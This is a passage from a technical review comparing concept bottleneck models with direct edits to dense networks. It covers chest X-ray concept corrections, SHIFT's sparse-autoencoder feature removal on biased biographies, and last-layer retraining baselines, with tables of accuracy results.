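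The CBM had the advantage in concept labels. It trained on labels for about 43,400 images, compared with about 5,400 for the fine-tuned network.

Other differences favoured the dense network. Its AUROC was already higher before correction, 0.808 against 0.765, which explains part of its lead afterwards. It was also fine-tuned on additional images, held back from the CBM's training set. Most importantly, its fine-tuning used randomly chosen corrections from an oracle, as did the evaluation. The CBM was not trained with corrections, although methods for this exist, such as the training used in IntCEM.

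Laguna and colleagues offer some evidence that practice doesn't explain everything. The label predictor in an independent CBM learns from true concept values, which is a form of practice, yet independent, sequential and joint CBMs performed about equally on these X-rays. However, independent training never includes a mixture of true and predicted concepts, which is what the predictor receives when an expert corrects only some of them.

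The comparison with the post-hoc bottleneck is cleaner because both models started from the same network, used the same labeled images and had nearly the same AUROC before correction (0.808 and 0.801). Corrections improved the dense network but barely helped the bottleneck or made it worse. Adding a residual to the bottleneck raised its accuracy slightly but did not make corrections more effective. Here too, only the dense network had been trained on corrections, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of keeping the network whole.

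The choice of answer weakens the medical interpretation. If the oracle reports pneumonia, the X-ray has a finding, so a one-line rule would get most of the answers from the 13 concepts. A doctor who had checked all 13 would not need a model to tell her whether the X-ray showed anything. The untouched network's failure is therefore more striking, since it received nearly the whole answer and did not use it. But fine-tuning may have taught m little more than to report a finding whenever any concept is present.

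The probes were also weak. The area under the precision-recall curve, a demanding measure for rare findings, averaged 0.17 for the probes on the dense network and 0.22 for the CBM. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits through an inaccurate probe are likely to be spurious and may do harm. With scores this low, an expert would see many wrong findings on the X-rays in either model, and nobody has tested whether she would notice and correct them.

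### Deleting a direction from the final layer

Removing a shortcut requires a global edit, such as pruning in a bottleneck model. A dense network allows a similar edit, and the difference between the two edits is easy to see when the layers are linear.

For example, a post-hoc bottleneck might give a class a weight of 1 on stripes, whose vector is (1, 0), and a weight of 1 on grass, whose vector is (0.6, 0.8). The class's weight vector in the representation space is then (1.6, 0.8). Pruning stripes leaves (0.6, 0.8), and the class score still rises by 0.6 for every unit the representation moves in the stripes direction, because the grass vector overlaps with it. A developer who edits a dense final layer with the same weight vector, (1.6, 0.8), can subtract the whole component along stripes. This leaves (0, 0.8), and the class score no longer depends on that direction.

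Both edits need a vector for "stripes" and a human judgement that stripes are irrelevant. The second is more thorough, but it also removes any part of "grass" that lay along the stripes direction. Neither can remove a cue that the network stores in other directions.

Researchers have also tried editing dense networks without a concept list. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats a spurious feature as a fictitious subclass inside a real class and removes it with a method for making a network forget a class. The method changes a single weight after training and lets the developer choose how strongly to suppress the feature. The paper reports that it matches or outperforms leading methods for the same problem.

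### Trimming features from a language model

At least one published experiment, on text, compares a direct edit with a bottleneck. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed SHIFT, a method in which a person deletes the internal features of a classifier that are irrelevant to its task.

The method relies on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

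z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

The directions v are the features, the amounts a are mostly zero for any one text, b is a constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The features come without names, so a person works out what each one stands for by reading the passages in which it is most active.

SHIFT has four steps, the last of them optional:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect.
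2. Inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero for every input.
4. Retrain the edited classifier on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of short professional biographies. The training texts were all about male professors or female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test texts had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. They found 67 features in step 1 and judged 55 of them irrelevant, most obviously those that promote words associated with women.

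Their bottleneck baseline is Concept Bottleneck Probing, which they adapted from a method for images. It trains a classifier whose only inputs are the similarities between the language model's representation and a set of concept vectors. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test texts. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 would mean that the classifier doesn't use gender.

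| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept Bottleneck Probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced texts | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

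SHIFT beat the bottleneck by 5 points on profession and 8 on the worst group, and retraining widened the gap. The bottleneck still removed most of the problem, but its answers matched gender 60.1% of the time, so some gender information reached them through its concept scores.

Retraining worked much better here than it did for Enouen and Galhotra, whose bottlenecks picked up new background concepts when retrained on the biased images. Marks and colleagues also retrained on biased data, in which gender predicted every label, but the classifier's predictions matched gender slightly less often afterward. Perhaps deleting 55 features left too little information about gender for the classifier to relearn it, while many other concepts in the bottlenecks still carried information about the birds' backgrounds.

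The comparison is not quite even. In SHIFT, researchers read through 67 features one at a time. Marks and colleagues stress that the method does not require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but in this test the researchers knew it was gender. For the bottleneck, the paper describes only a training step, with no person pruning the result. SHIFT also needs a sparse autoencoder for each part of the model, 19 in all, each trained on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This training takes computing time but no human labels.

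It is also debatable whether SHIFT edits the dense network "directly", because its sparse features act like a concept layer with names added afterwards, and ε acts like a residual. In the autoencoders Marks and colleagues used, ε accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variation in the representations. Editing individual neurons instead did much worse, and Marks and colleagues abandoned a human-guided version because almost none of the neurons made sense to them.

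Later work mostly refined the method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) swapped in autoencoders specialised for the subject, which raised the worst-group accuracy of SHIFT without retraining from 76.0% to 88.5%. With retraining, the improvement was only half a point. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic score,

S = (A_edited − A_unedited) / (A_balanced − A_unedited),

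the share of the possible gain in accuracy that an edit achieves. On the figures in the table, SHIFT scores 0.86, Concept Bottleneck Probing 0.69 and the neuron edit 0.44. *SAEBench* (2025) extended the test to product reviews. It chooses features with a probe trained to predict the spurious signal, so it uses exactly the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without. These benchmarks rank autoencoders against one another, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether such rankings can be trusted. They do not compare feature deletion with a bottleneck.

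### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair comparison would give both sides the same data and human help and start them at similar accuracy. The table covers the four closest attempts.

| Comparison | Data | Help from people or an oracle | Before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned dense network and joint CBM, X-rays | CBM had concept labels for eight times as many images | Same corrections, but only the dense network practised | AUROC 0.808 and 0.765 |
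| Fine-tuned dense network and post-hoc bottleneck, X-rays | Same | Same corrections, but only the dense network practised | AUROC 0.808 and 0.801 |
| SHIFT and Concept Bottleneck Probing, biographies | Same biographies, plus a large body of unlabeled text for SHIFT | 67 features judged by hand, against a set of concept vectors | 61.9% for SHIFT; the bottleneck has no unedited version |
| Adversarial training of a dense classifier and two bottlenecks, gender bias | Same | Same gender labels | 44.1%, against 41.5% and 43.4% |

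The last row, from Tong and colleagues, is the most even, with the two sides gaining about equally. But adversarial training does not edit a concept, so it doesn't test the main advantage claimed for bottlenecks.

The obvious alternative to pruning is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson described in 2022. It refits only a network's final layer, using data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer. This normally requires labels for the spurious feature. Enouen and Galhotra's CBDebug instead computes a weight for each training image from concept scores. These weights could also be used to refit the final layer of the original dense network, but Enouen and Galhotra applied them only to bottlenecks.

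Enouen and Galhotra did run two methods that need no human feedback, and the results are a reason for caution. Just Train Twice (JTT) and Learning from Failure (LfF) both give more weight to training images that are hard for a biased model. The researchers applied both methods to PIP-Net, which uses image patches as concepts, so this is still not an edit to a dense network. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

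| Method | Human feedback | Birds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PIP-Net | None | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Spurious concepts removed | Yes | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 75.4 | 56.0 |
| CBDebug | Yes | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Learning from Failure did about a point better than removing the concepts that people had marked, though the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. On this evidence, an automatic method can do as well as removing the marked concepts, and people's judgements were worth using only when they also guided the retraining.

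A direct test of pruning would start with one trained network and one list of concepts that people had marked as spurious, then compare four edits on the same shifted images: pruning and rescaling a post-hoc bottleneck, deleting the marked directions from the dense final layer, refitting that layer with CBDebug's weights, and refitting it with weights that ignore the marks. Only the comparison between the last two would show how much the marks help a dense network. None of the studies by Yuksekgonul, Enouen, Laguna, Marks and their colleagues includes this test.

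Two other comparisons are missing from the evidence on correcting single inputs. Laguna and colleagues did not train a bottleneck on the random corrections they used to train their dense network. They also tested all models on data from the same source as the training data. An edited representation keeps everything that the probe does not read, much like the residual in a hybrid model, so noisy images could spoil corrections to a dense network in the same way.
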